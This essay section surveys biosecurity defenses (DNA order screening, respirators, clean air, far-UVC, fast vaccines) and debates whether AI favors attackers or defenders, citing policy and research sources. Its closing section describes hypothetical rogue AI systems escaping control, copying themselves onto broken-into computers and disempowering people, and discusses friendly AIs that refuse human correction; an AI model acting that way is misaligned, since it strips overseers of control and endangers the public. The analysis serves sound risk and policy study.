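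### Screening DNA orders

Biologists routinely order custom DNA from specialist companies, or make it in their own laboratories with a machine called a benchtop synthesizer. To screen an order, a company first compares its sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA, according to Gammack in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. His own company sells synthetic DNA and already screens orders this way.

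Screening is one of the few measures that both sides of the debate over restricting access to AI support. Kapoor and Narayanan favor it. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to require it.

American companies have mostly screened orders voluntarily. The US health department recommended baseline standards but did not require them (HHS, 2023). Gammack calls the industry's own scheme "largely an honor system." Checks cost money and delay orders, so a company that skips them may win the sale. He also warns that checking orders against a database works less well for dangerous sequences that don't resemble anything already known.

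On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a stricter policy that will require anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative describes the requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* A supplier must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) through software that NIST, the federal standards agency, has verified. It must also confirm who its customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, apart from limited offline use. Violators can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole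 university.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a future administration could revise it. NIST's work depends on funding it may not get. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, cites Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, who points out that the policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to replace or buy back those machines but doesn't require it.

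Congress could cover private buyers too. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules. That bill and a House bill, H.R. 10197, were still pending in November, and NTI wants Congress to combine them.

California has moved faster, and its bill became law on September 30, according to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026) analyzed the May version, which required makers of benchtop machines to follow the 2024 federal framework. The White House has since replaced that framework, which shows that state and federal rules can easily diverge.

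American rules also can't bind foreign suppliers that don't sell to American customers. China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which recommends putting screening on the agenda of US-China talks on AI. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about economic pressure, since many foreign companies may screen without a treaty if they must do so to sell in the American market.

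Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, has set targets for 2030. It wants more than 80 percent of providers to screen orders and customers, and 90 percent to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If the second figure applied only to companies that screen, about 72 percent of all providers would catch a dangerous order, which would be a serious obstacle but not a reliable barrier. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written by the funder's staff, acknowledges that technical advances have already forced them to change their strategy and that screening could become less robust than they had hoped. The staff also know of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

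### Lone attackers and states

How much a barrier like screening helps depends on who is trying to get past it. In August 2026, RAND published a plan with nine measures for preventing a large biological attack that uses AI. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the measures are meant to limit access to dangerous information and materials, detect signs of misuse, and deter attackers.

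RAND expects barriers to work best against individuals with few resources, who might fail because they can't get one necessary material or piece of information. A state has its own laboratories and specialists, so it may not need to buy anything from a company that screens. RAND's summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* concludes that defenders have to persuade such attackers that an attack would have too severe consequences for them or achieve too little.

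RAND wants companies to share reports of suspicious requests. An AI developer, a DNA supplier and an equipment seller might each see one odd request from the same person and not have enough reason to act, but together the requests could show a pattern. Somebody would need to run a central system for these reports, and it would inevitably collect information about many innocent scientists. The new federal policy goes partway by having screeners report flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI.

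Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, also wants to limit who can see the biological data most open to misuse. She told Axios that legitimate scientists should get tiered access. This resembles differential access to AI models and has the same drawback, since restricting public data could slow the research that produces new medicines.

Preparation can deter an attack, because a weapon that wouldn't spread far is less useful. Sherwood-Randall builds the Belfer Center's plan around this idea, with chapters on readiness, response and resilience that cover emergency measures, private supply chains and help for other countries. Deterrence probably works better on governments, which have something to lose, than on a cult that wants to cause a catastrophe. But a government may hope to avoid blame. CGSR (2026), a security research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reports that experts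 widely expect any biological attack to be covert, so deterrence would depend on working out quickly who was responsible.

### Respirators

If prevention fails, a respirator protects its wearer immediately, whatever virus is in the air. An N95, the standard American disposable model, filters out at least 95 percent of particles in a laboratory test. In practice, much of the leakage is around the edges, so fit matters as much as the filter. Under American workplace rules, a properly fitted respirator is assumed to let in at most a tenth of the contamination in the surrounding air if it is a half-face model, and at most a fiftieth if it is full-face.

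Reusable respirators, called elastomerics, have a rubber or silicone facepiece with replaceable filters. They suit a stockpile because one can replace many disposables. Equipping 40 million essential workers would cost $1.2 billion at an assumed $30 per respirator, or $120 million a year if the respirators lasted ten years in storage. That annual cost is a third of what the CDC used to spend on genomic surveillance. The estimate excludes spare filters, warehouses and fit testing.

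Some reusable models release the wearer's breath through an unfiltered valve, so they protect the wearer better than the people nearby. They also make it harder to talk, and many people find them uncomfortable over a whole shift. The protection factors apply to trained workers who wear their respirators correctly, and the general public would get less protection.

### Ventilation and filtration

Ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air, and filtration passes indoor air through a material that catches particles. Engineers measure both in air changes per hour. One air change per hour means the room receives clean air equal to its volume every hour.

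If an infected person breathes out virus at a steady rate and the air mixes well, the amount in the air settles at a level inversely proportional to the rate of removal. Increasing air changes from two to four an hour cuts the amount of virus by half, but increasing them from four to six removes only a third of what is left. The CDC has recommended aiming for at least five air changes an hour.

A simple filter can provide most of that. The Corsi-Rosenthal box is a household fan taped to several furnace filters, with parts costing roughly $100 or less. Dal Porto and colleagues tested one in 2022 and found that it delivered at least 600 cubic feet of clean air a minute, enough for 4.8 air changes an hour in a 7,500-cubic-foot classroom. The box is noisy at full speed, so a teacher may well turn it down.

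It is much harder to measure how many infections clean air prevents. Giorgio Buonanno and colleagues (2022) compared more than 10,000 classrooms in Italy's Marche region during the COVID pandemic. They found that students' risk of infection was at least 74 percent lower in rooms with mechanical ventilation than in rooms that relied on windows. But only about 300 classrooms had mechanical ventilation, and they were not chosen at random. Schools with newer buildings may have differed in other ways. Clean air also does little for two people talking face to face, because one inhales the other's breath before the room's air has diluted it.

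### Far-UVC light

Far-UVC is ultraviolet light with a wavelength of around 222 nanometers. It damages viruses and bacteria, but the dead outer layer of the skin and the film of tears over the eye absorb most of it. Far-UVC lamps can therefore shine directly into an occupied room. Older germicidal lamps use a longer wavelength that can burn the skin and eyes, so installers keep the light near the ceiling or inside air ducts.

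Eadie and colleagues (2022) continuously released bacteria into a room-sized chamber with five far-UVC lamps. The lamps cut the number of live bacteria in the air by about 98 percent within five minutes. Ventilation alone would have needed an additional 184 air changes an hour to achieve the same result, far more than an ordinary building can provide.

The evidence for far-UVC has important gaps. The chamber test measured bacteria in the air, not whether people got sick. In a randomized trial of germicidal ultraviolet units in Australian aged-care homes, Brass and colleagues (2025) found no statistically significant reduction in respiratory infections on the trial's main measure. Cleaning the air in some rooms can't stop people from infecting each other elsewhere.

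The lamps also produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs and reacts with other chemicals indoors, so rooms still need ventilation. Experts have disagreed about how much far-UVC is safe for the eyes. In 2022 an American professional body set its eight-hour limit at 161 millijoules per square centimeter, seven times the international guideline of 23. A lower limit requires dimmer lamps, which disinfect more slowly. The lamps have also been expensive, typically costing at least several hundred dollars each. Long-term studies of people who live and work under the lamps would help settle the safety question, and buyers would be wise to wait for them before installing far-UVC in every school.

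### How partial measures combine

None of these measures has to be perfect, because several moderate reductions in transmission can stop an outbreak. The reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects. Above 1, the outbreak grows, and below 1 it shrinks. Suppose a virus starts at 5, respirators halve that number, cleaner air halves it again, and far-UVC cuts the remainder by 30 percent:

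5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.875, or about 0.88

At that level, 1,000 infections would lead to about 7,000 more before the outbreak died out. Without the far-UVC, the reproduction number would be 1.25 and the outbreak would keep growing. The table applies the same three reductions to other viruses.

| Starting number | After respirators | After cleaner air | After far-UVC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
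| 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 18 | 9 | 4.5 | 3.2 |

The three measures stop any virus that starts below about 5.7. Above that, they only slow it down.

Multiplying the reductions assumes that each measure removes the same share of transmission whether or not the others are in use. This assumption fails if the measures all protect the same places. Suppose half of all transmission happens in workplaces and half at home. Respirators that stopped every workplace infection would lower the number from 5 to 2.5. Adding perfect air cleaning in the same workplaces would leave it at 2.5, because all the remaining infections happen at home.

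Uneven use among people causes the same problem. Suppose half the population wears respirators that block 90 percent of the virus in both directions, and everybody mixes freely. The reproduction number falls from 5 to about 2.5. If the people who wear respirators also have clean air in their offices, the clean air adds very little, because most of the remaining transmission is among people who have neither. If those people also spend most of their time with each other, the reproduction number within their group stays closer to 5. A health agency would therefore gain more by protecting crowded homes and buses that have no measures in place than by adding a third measure to a modern office.

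### Vaccines in 100 days

Once scientists have the pathogen's genome, they can design vaccines and drugs against it. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, promotes the 100 Days Mission. The mission aims to have a vaccine ready for initial authorization and large-scale manufacturing within 100 days of recognizing a new pandemic threat. The first fully tested COVID vaccine took 326 days from the publication of the virus's genome to authorization in Britain.

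Moderna's vaccine took slightly longer, 342 days to authorization in the United States, and its public milestones show where the time went.

| Stage | Days | How to shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 2 | AI, though little time remains to save |
| Making the first doses and preparing the first trial | 63 | Prototype vaccines and factories that are ready to switch |
| Early trials and preparing the large trial | 133 | Trial sites and plans agreed in advance |
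| Running the large trial until its first result | 112 | Measuring immune responses instead of waiting for infections |
| Final analysis, review and authorization | 32 | Regulators who examine data as they arrive |

If AI had eliminated the design stage, Moderna would have saved two days out of 342. Meeting the 100-day target would mean cutting the middle three stages from 308 days to fewer than 100. CEPI's main idea is to do much of that work before an outbreak. Scientists would develop a prototype vaccine for each important virus family, test its safety and learn what dose works. When a new member of the family appeared, they would reuse the prototype, changing only the part that trains the immune system to recognize the virus. This plan would work reasonably well for an engineered virus from a familiar family, but might not for one that combined unusual features.

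AI can help more with the preparation. It can predict which parts of a virus will change least, choose promising candidates and plan trials. According to Axios, Anthropic announced in August 2026 that Claude had designed protein binders for 14 targets. Protein binders are molecules that attach to a chosen target. Designing them is an important early step toward a drug, but most of the testing comes later. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) calls on the US government to invest in AI for countermeasures, surveillance and diagnostics.

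Biology limits how fast a vaccine trial can go. Moderna gave its two doses 28 days apart and started its main count of infections 14 days after the second, or 42 days after the first. A better AI model can't make the immune system respond faster, although a good single-dose vaccine would save some of those days. Manufacturing also involves waiting, because a conventional sterility test takes 14 days to show whether any microbes grow.

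Delivery begins after the 100 days are over. The United States took about four months from its first COVID vaccinations to give half of all adults at least one dose. In low-income countries, fewer than one person in ten had received a dose by the end of 2021.

### Broad-spectrum drugs and vaccines

A broad-spectrum drug works against several related viruses, so a country could make and store it before an outbreak. Scientists had already tested remdesivir on Ebola patients when COVID appeared, so hospitals could begin trials within weeks. But it had done worse than other treatments against Ebola, and its benefits against COVID were modest. Broad-spectrum drugs are hard to develop because viruses have few parts in common for a drug to attack. A drug can instead target something in human cells that many viruses use, but then it is more likely to harm the patient.

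If a broadly protective vaccine covered most coronaviruses, people could take it years before a new coronavirus emerged, so they wouldn't have to wait for trials during an outbreak. PopVax, an Indian company that Buterin's Balvi fund supports, is working on a more limited version, a COVID vaccine called PVX-001 that is meant to protect against many variants. The company uses AI to design the vaccine and RNA to deliver it.

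By March 2026, PopVax had used its Hyderabad plant to make the batch for its first clinical trials, which it expected to begin in Australia within months, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Backs PopVax’s Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push* (2026). Its founder, Soham Sankaran, started with less than $50,000 and no background in biology. The company's other backers include the Gates Foundation.

PVX-001 is open source, so manufacturers anywhere can study, copy and change its formula. This could help countries that waited longest for COVID vaccines. But manufacturers also need specialized ingredients, trained staff and a regulator's approval. Buterin presented the clinical batch as proof that d/acc is producing results. The batch shows that a small new company can get a vaccine as far as human trials, but PopVax took four years to do so, and the batch can't show whether the vaccine protects anyone.

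### Esvelt's "Delay, Detect, Defend"

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, prioritizes these measures differently from most vaccine programs. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), he plans for a future in which thousands of people could start a new pandemic.

- **Delay** means keeping that number small for as long as possible. Esvelt would discourage research that identifies viruses capable of causing pandemics, make those who take such risks liable for the damage, and screen DNA orders. He has welcomed the new American policy and hopes it will lead companies to screen all their customers, according to 王.
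- **Detect** means finding any spreading pathogen early, with the untargeted sequencing of wastewater and travelers that SecureBio now develops.
- **Defend** means giving essential workers excellent respirators and making indoor air safe, so that food, water, power and medical care continue while everyone else reduces contact.

Esvelt puts physical protection ahead of vaccines because even a 100-day vaccine could be too slow. Scientists in southern Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID in late November 2021. CDC blood surveys found that the share of Americans with antibodies from infection rose from about 34 percent that December to about 58 percent in February 2022. A vaccine designed on the day of the first report and ready 100 days later would have missed most of that wave. If several new pathogens appeared at once, each would need its own vaccine, while the same respirator would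 work against any that spread through the air.

His argument is persuasive about the first few months of an outbreak but weaker about what follows. People can't wear respirators indefinitely, and a society that only holds a virus back remains vulnerable whenever it relaxes its precautions. Lasting protection usually comes from vaccines. Physical protection against airborne disease also does little against a pathogen that spreads through food, water or insects. Gronvall would put more money into vaccine development and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural pandemics. The two approaches compete for funding but help at different stages of an outbreak.

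### Will people use them?

Getting people to wear respirators is a serious problem. Abaluck and colleagues (2022) ran a randomized trial in 600 Bangladeshi villages during the COVID pandemic. In some villages, they gave out free masks and had promoters spend weeks encouraging people to wear them. The share of people wearing masks properly rose from 13 to 42 percent, so most people still did not wear them properly. Confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9 percent, but the trial used cloth and surgical masks, which filter much less than respirators.

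In the earlier example, respirators halved transmission because half the population wore them. If only 42 percent wore them, the reproduction number after all three measures would be about 1.02 instead of 0.88, and the outbreak would slowly grow. A plan that depends so closely on public cooperation needs a larger margin of safety.

Esvelt's plan reduces this difficulty by focusing on essential workers. Employers can require respirators, check that they fit and train workers to use them, as many hospitals and factories already do. People would probably also be more careful if a disease were much deadlier than COVID, but relying on that would be risky, because they would become frightened too late if symptoms took a long time to appear.

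Clean air and far-UVC avoid most of the compliance problem because a building's owner makes one decision for everyone inside. The owner still has to pay, often with little idea of how much illness the equipment will prevent. A government could pay for the equipment in schools and hospitals, or add clean-air standards to its building codes. Filters are easier to justify than most emergency equipment because they also remove smoke and may prevent ordinary colds and flu.

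Stockpiles depend on governments, which tend to lose interest between emergencies. The United States distributed about 85 million N95 respirators from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID arrived. Reusable respirators would make that mistake less likely, since a country could buy them once and keep them for years. Handing them out in advance would help more, because a power company that keeps respirators on site doesn't have to wait for a delivery during an outbreak.

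## Does better AI help attackers more than defenders?

In cybersecurity, better AI will probably help attackers more at first, but it could help defenders more once they can find and fix nearly all the flaws in their software. The outlook is worse in biology, where one successful attack could start a pandemic and a new vaccine takes months to reach people. The number of attackers also matters. A defense that stops 199 out of 200 attempts will probably hold against ten attackers who each try once, but it will almost certainly fail at least once against a thousand.

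### Why more effort can help attackers first

If AI makes attackers and defenders equally better at finding software flaws, the two improvements may not cancel out. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) explain why in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, using the example of a country that builds a wall along its border. If the country can afford to wall only half of the border, an invader can go around the end. Doubling the budget completes the wall and makes it much more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line, a chain of forts, didn't extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the German army went around it.

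In their software model, an attacker wants zero-days, which are flaws that he knows about and the defender doesn't. The program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, both at random, and the defender repairs every flaw she finds. On average, the attacker is left with:

zero-days = A × (N − D) ÷ N

The attacker's expected number of zero-days is the number of flaws he finds multiplied by the share of flaws the defender has missed. If a program has ten flaws and each side finds two, the attacker expects 1.6 zero-days. He expects 2.5 if each side finds five, 1.6 if each finds eight, and none if each finds all ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

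The last few discoveries help the defender most. If she has found five of the ten flaws, the attacker has to find only two to expect that one of them is a flaw she missed, but if she has found nine, he has to find all ten.

In practice, repairs lag far behind discovery. By November 2026, open-source maintainers had repaired only 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported. The table extends the model to cover unrepaired flaws, again for a program with ten flaws.

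| Flaws each side finds | Usable by the attacker if the defender repairs all she finds | If she repairs half | If she repairs 12 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.0 | 8.8 |

When the defender repairs half or less of the flaws she finds, every increase in searching shown in the table helps the attacker. Better AI for finding flaws therefore starts to favor defenders only where repairs keep up with discoveries. Mozilla may already have reached that stage with Firefox, but most volunteer projects have not.

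The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both use similar AI tools, they may find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender because she can repair the flaws the attacker knows about. The PHP flaw that three groups found independently suggests that this happens. The model further assumes that programmers add no new flaws in the meantime. In reality, defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them, which is easier in a memory-safe language.

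Not every kind of attack follows this pattern. It holds only if defenders can cover every route and if fully covering a route stops the attack there. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defense probably doesn't meet these conditions, because interceptors miss and would get in each other's way long before they formed a solid wall. Suppose each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of hitting its missile. If an attacker fires ten missiles at a ship and the ship fires ten interceptors, one missile gets through on average. If each side fires 100, ten get through on average, so equal growth on both sides leaves the ship worse off.

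Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to later research. In biology, better AI could plausibly favor either attackers or defenders, depending on the defense. Defenders who rely on vaccines have to develop a separate one for each new pathogen, while the same air filters, installed in every building, would work against any airborne virus.

### Does history show a stable balance?

Some people doubt that new technology shifts the balance between attackers and defenders much. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, points out that computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet neither hackers nor defenders have won outright. Someone in the 1970s might have predicted disaster on learning that terrorists would one day carry more computing power in their pockets than IBM had ever produced. Reading a human genome has become about a million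 times cheaper, with no noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of people who die in war each year varied enormously between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, although armies went from swords to airstrikes.

Maxwell Tabarrok argues that most attackers also have to defend themselves. An invader has to hold the land it conquers, and hackers need good security of their own. A technology that makes attacks easier therefore leaves its users more exposed to attack too.

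He also argued in *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* (2024) that the more a new weapon threatens to destroy, the more its targets can afford to spend on stopping it. In the 19th century, an assassin had to get close to an American president because guns were inaccurate at long range. Accurate rifles removed that protection, but presidents now travel in armored cars and speak behind bulletproof glass. Similarly, if $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would buy any defense that cost less than the carrier.

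This is a good argument against assuming that defenders will do nothing. But it holds only if an effective defense exists at an affordable price and somebody buys it before the attack. The Secret Service has a large budget and one president to protect at a time, while a small hospital may be unable to afford a defense that would be worth the money to its patients.

In *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, who works on AI law and policy, questions the use of war deaths as historical evidence because they don't measure how easy it is to attack. When defense has the advantage, wars can drag on and kill more people, as the First World War did. The abstract of *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* describes a model with a similar result, in which states do worst when offense has a moderate advantage. A large advantage makes war more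 likely but also shorter and smaller. War deaths could therefore stay flat even if the balance changed a lot.

O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States control about 30 percent of the world's land, while he is almost certain that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled less than 1 percent. That looks like the result of a long series of successful attacks. The deadliest wars have also killed a growing share of the world's population. One commenter replied that this may be because more countries now fight at the same time. The English Civil War, for example, killed an estimated 4.5 percent of the local population but barely affected the global death rate.

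The balance between attack and defense has clearly shifted in some periods. In ancient China, a school of thinkers called the Mohists helped cities build better walls, which reduced the toll of invasions until attackers developed better siege methods, according to 80,000 Hours' summary of its interview with Buterin, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration* (2024). Even if the balance is stable on average over 600 years, cities can still fall during periods that favor attackers.

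Tabarrok's evidence is also mostly about states and ordinary criminals, so we can learn little from it about how much harm one person can do, which has grown since the invention of explosives and rapid-fire guns. The lack of biological attacks may mean that few people have tried, or that cheap sequencing wasn't what they were missing. It doesn't show that the world could stop a capable group that did try.

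### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom takes the possibility of a sudden change much more seriously. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

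His main example is an alternative history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could try to keep the method secret, but other scientists would rediscover it. Governments could also try to confiscate glass, but it would be everywhere. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, but nobody knew that before physicists investigated.

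The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless society changes a great deal. Bostrom defines devastation as killing at least 15 percent of the world's people, or cutting global economic output by more than half for over a decade. The changes would have to address at least one of three features of the present world:

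- Governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes.
- There is no reliable way to make countries cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

He calls those few the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks it could plausibly include more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. Very few of them could make a nuclear bomb today. The danger is that a new technology could give them the ability to cause that kind of destruction.

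Bostrom still supports differential technology development, but says it can't solve the problem alone if a protection is much harder to develop than the weapon, or if attackers keep the advantage even after both technologies mature. He examines extremely effective policing as a general solution to dangers from individuals. In one version, everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI checks the recordings for signs of an attack. At $140 a person each year, this would cost less than 1 percent of the world's economic output. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of such surveillance and doesn't claim they are small, and anyone who shares Buterin's fear of permanent dictatorship would consider them enormous.

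Tabarrok replied in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that a government with such power might not use it to prevent pandemics, and might even cause them. He would rely on antidote technologies, and argued that their cost matters relative to the cost of an attack. If it costs an attacker $5 to infect each person, then a vaccine at $1 a dose or a mask at 50 cents could be enough. One critic answered that an antidote has to be deployed as well as invented. An attacker may need to use a dangerous technology only once, in one place, while a protection may have to work everywhere all the time.

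History can't settle this disagreement, because a black ball would by definition be something new. Bostrom calls his hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Tabarrok gives good reasons to expect that most new weapons won't be black balls, but ruling out the hypothesis would require that none of them are.

### The many-attackers problem

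Even without a black ball, a large number of attackers can defeat a very good defense. If N groups each make one independent attempt with a chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table shows how quickly this chance rises.

| Attempts | Each has a 0.5% chance | Each has a 0.05% chance | Each has a 0.005% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
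| 100 | 39% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 39% | 4.9% |

Ten times as many attempts cancel out a tenfold improvement in defense. If the spread of AI raises the number of attempts from 100 to 1,000, defenders have to cut the success rate from 0.5 to 0.05 percent to keep the chance of at least one success at 39 percent. To lower that chance to about 5 percent, they would have to stop all but one attempt in 20,000.

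This is decisive when a single success would be catastrophic, as with a virus that could spread around the world. It also limits what denying access can achieve. If restrictions stopped half of the 1,000 attempts, the risk at the original success rate would fall only from 99 to 92 percent. Bostrom similarly estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from technologies that empower individuals by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows even roughly how many attackers it would take to cause a disaster.

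The calculation is much less worrying when the harm from each success is limited. If attackers make 1,000 attempts, each with a 0.5 percent chance of success, they succeed about five times. If each success shuts down one hospital's computers for a week, people may die, but society survives and can learn from the first attack how to prevent the next. Total damage is then the measure that matters, and halving the number of attempts halves it.

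It also matters whether attempts fail independently. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a shared barrier stops every attacker, such as the need for a material that none of them can get. If the barrier fails, each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success. The average success rate is still 0.5 percent, but the chance of at least one success is about 10 percent, whether there are 100 attempts or 1,000. A barrier that every attacker has to pass is therefore especially valuable, which is a good argument for screening DNA orders. If it does fail, however, 1,000 attempts would produce about 50 successes, compared with about five if attempts failed independently at the same average rate.

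Wider access may also attract less capable attackers. If 100 attempts by organized groups each have a 0.5 percent chance of success, and 900 attempts by individuals each have a 0.05 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 61 percent, compared with 99 percent if all 1,000 had a 0.5 percent chance. Giving ten times as many people access to a tool also doesn't necessarily mean that ten times as many will try to kill someone with it. The tenfold rule applies to the number of serious attempts, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that number.

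### What the evidence shows in each field

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) point out in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that the same AI system can favor attackers in one field and defenders in another. They expect attackers to often have an advantage, because exploiting a weakness usually takes less coordination than protecting everything. *You Don’t Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* treats the idea of such a balance as a misconception for catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology. It makes more sense to ask whether AI favors attackers separately for each kind of attack.

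The evidence that AI helps attackers is strongest in cybersecurity. In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network that took 32 steps to break into and control completely. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI reported that the newest models were improving at its hacking tasks faster than the earlier trend suggested.

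These tests measure attacking ability rather than the balance between attack and defense. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. A company with good monitoring might have caught the intruder at step three. But many small organizations lack such monitoring, so the tests may fairly represent what they face.

In July 2026, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a short assessment of how AI affects attackers and defenders, which Homeland Security News Wire summarizes in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). The assessment concludes that AI will probably favor attackers in the near term because it reduces the time, skill and effort that an attack takes. In the long run, defenders could gain the advantage by using AI continuously to find and repair flaws, detect intruders and share warnings. According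 to the assessment, restricting access to the most advanced models may give defenders more time, but long-term security will probably depend more on resilient systems.

This closely resembles Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern and supports Toner's idea of an adaptation buffer. But it is a judgment by experts, who say the good outcome depends on investment and cooperation. They give no date for when the advantage might shift. One of them, Nadya Bliss of Arizona State University, adds that security will keep getting less attention than new products unless companies have a reason to care about it.

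The best direct evidence in biology is a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks similar to those in virus research. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

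The result is reassuring but not conclusive. Only about nine people in the whole trial finished the series, so the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers' best estimate was that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

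If AI multiplied the success rate of a whole attempt by 1.4, from 0.5 to 0.7 percent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would rise from 39 to about 50 percent. Even a modest effect would therefore matter, though the trial doesn't show that AI has such an effect on real attacks.

The models in the trial are also more than a year old, and AI has improved a great deal since. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. The trial is good evidence that earlier models were not very useful to novices doing laboratory work, even though the models did well on written biology tests. It is weak evidence about current models, and weaker still about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills that the participants lacked.

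The trial also leaves out defenders. A drug or vaccine designed with AI still has to be tested, manufactured and delivered, while a cybersecurity defender can sometimes find and repair a flaw on the same day. This difference in speed is the main reason to worry more about biology, even though the evidence that AI helps attackers is currently stronger in cybersecurity.

### When the attacker is an AI system

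So far the attackers have been people, but some researchers worry more about AI systems that escape human control and attack on their own. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disputes the common reply that friendly AI systems would protect people from dangerous ones. According to an abstract of Byrnes (2022), *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, friendly systems would fail in many scenarios. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) Attack may be easier than defense, the friendly systems may lack resources, and people may not trust them enough to let them act.

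The qualities that make a friendly AI safe to trust also make it slower and weaker in a fight against a rogue AI. Suppose a rogue AI copies itself onto thousands of computers it has broken into. A friendly AI might be able to remove the copies, but it would have to enter those computers too. Unlike the rogue AI, it would be held back because the law doesn't allow this, the owners haven't agreed, and its developers have trained it to wait for human approval.

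Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international cooperation or a more resilient society would solve this. The alternatives he sees as feasible are extreme: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, building a defense system on a massive scale, or giving up control to friendly AI systems that don't accept human correction.

His argument is most convincing when defenders have to chase an attacker through other people's systems. It applies less to protections that are already in place, such as a patched server or a building with air filtration, because these work without anyone's permission.

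O'Keefe adds two reasons why the historical record isn't very reassuring here. First, a short period of advantage could be enough, because an AI that permanently disempowered people wouldn't have to worry about what they invented later. Second, Tabarrok's point that attackers have to defend themselves might not apply, because an AI doesn't breathe, eat or catch diseases and so could use weapons that would be suicidal for a human army.

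In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) are pessimistic about Buterin's defensive acceleration because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use for attack than to defend against. Wei Dai similarly worries that a single field that favors attackers might be enough for a catastrophe. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards human extinction as the likely result of building AI far more capable than people with anything like today's methods. They would rather have governments build the ability to halt advanced AI development worldwide, and eventually use it.

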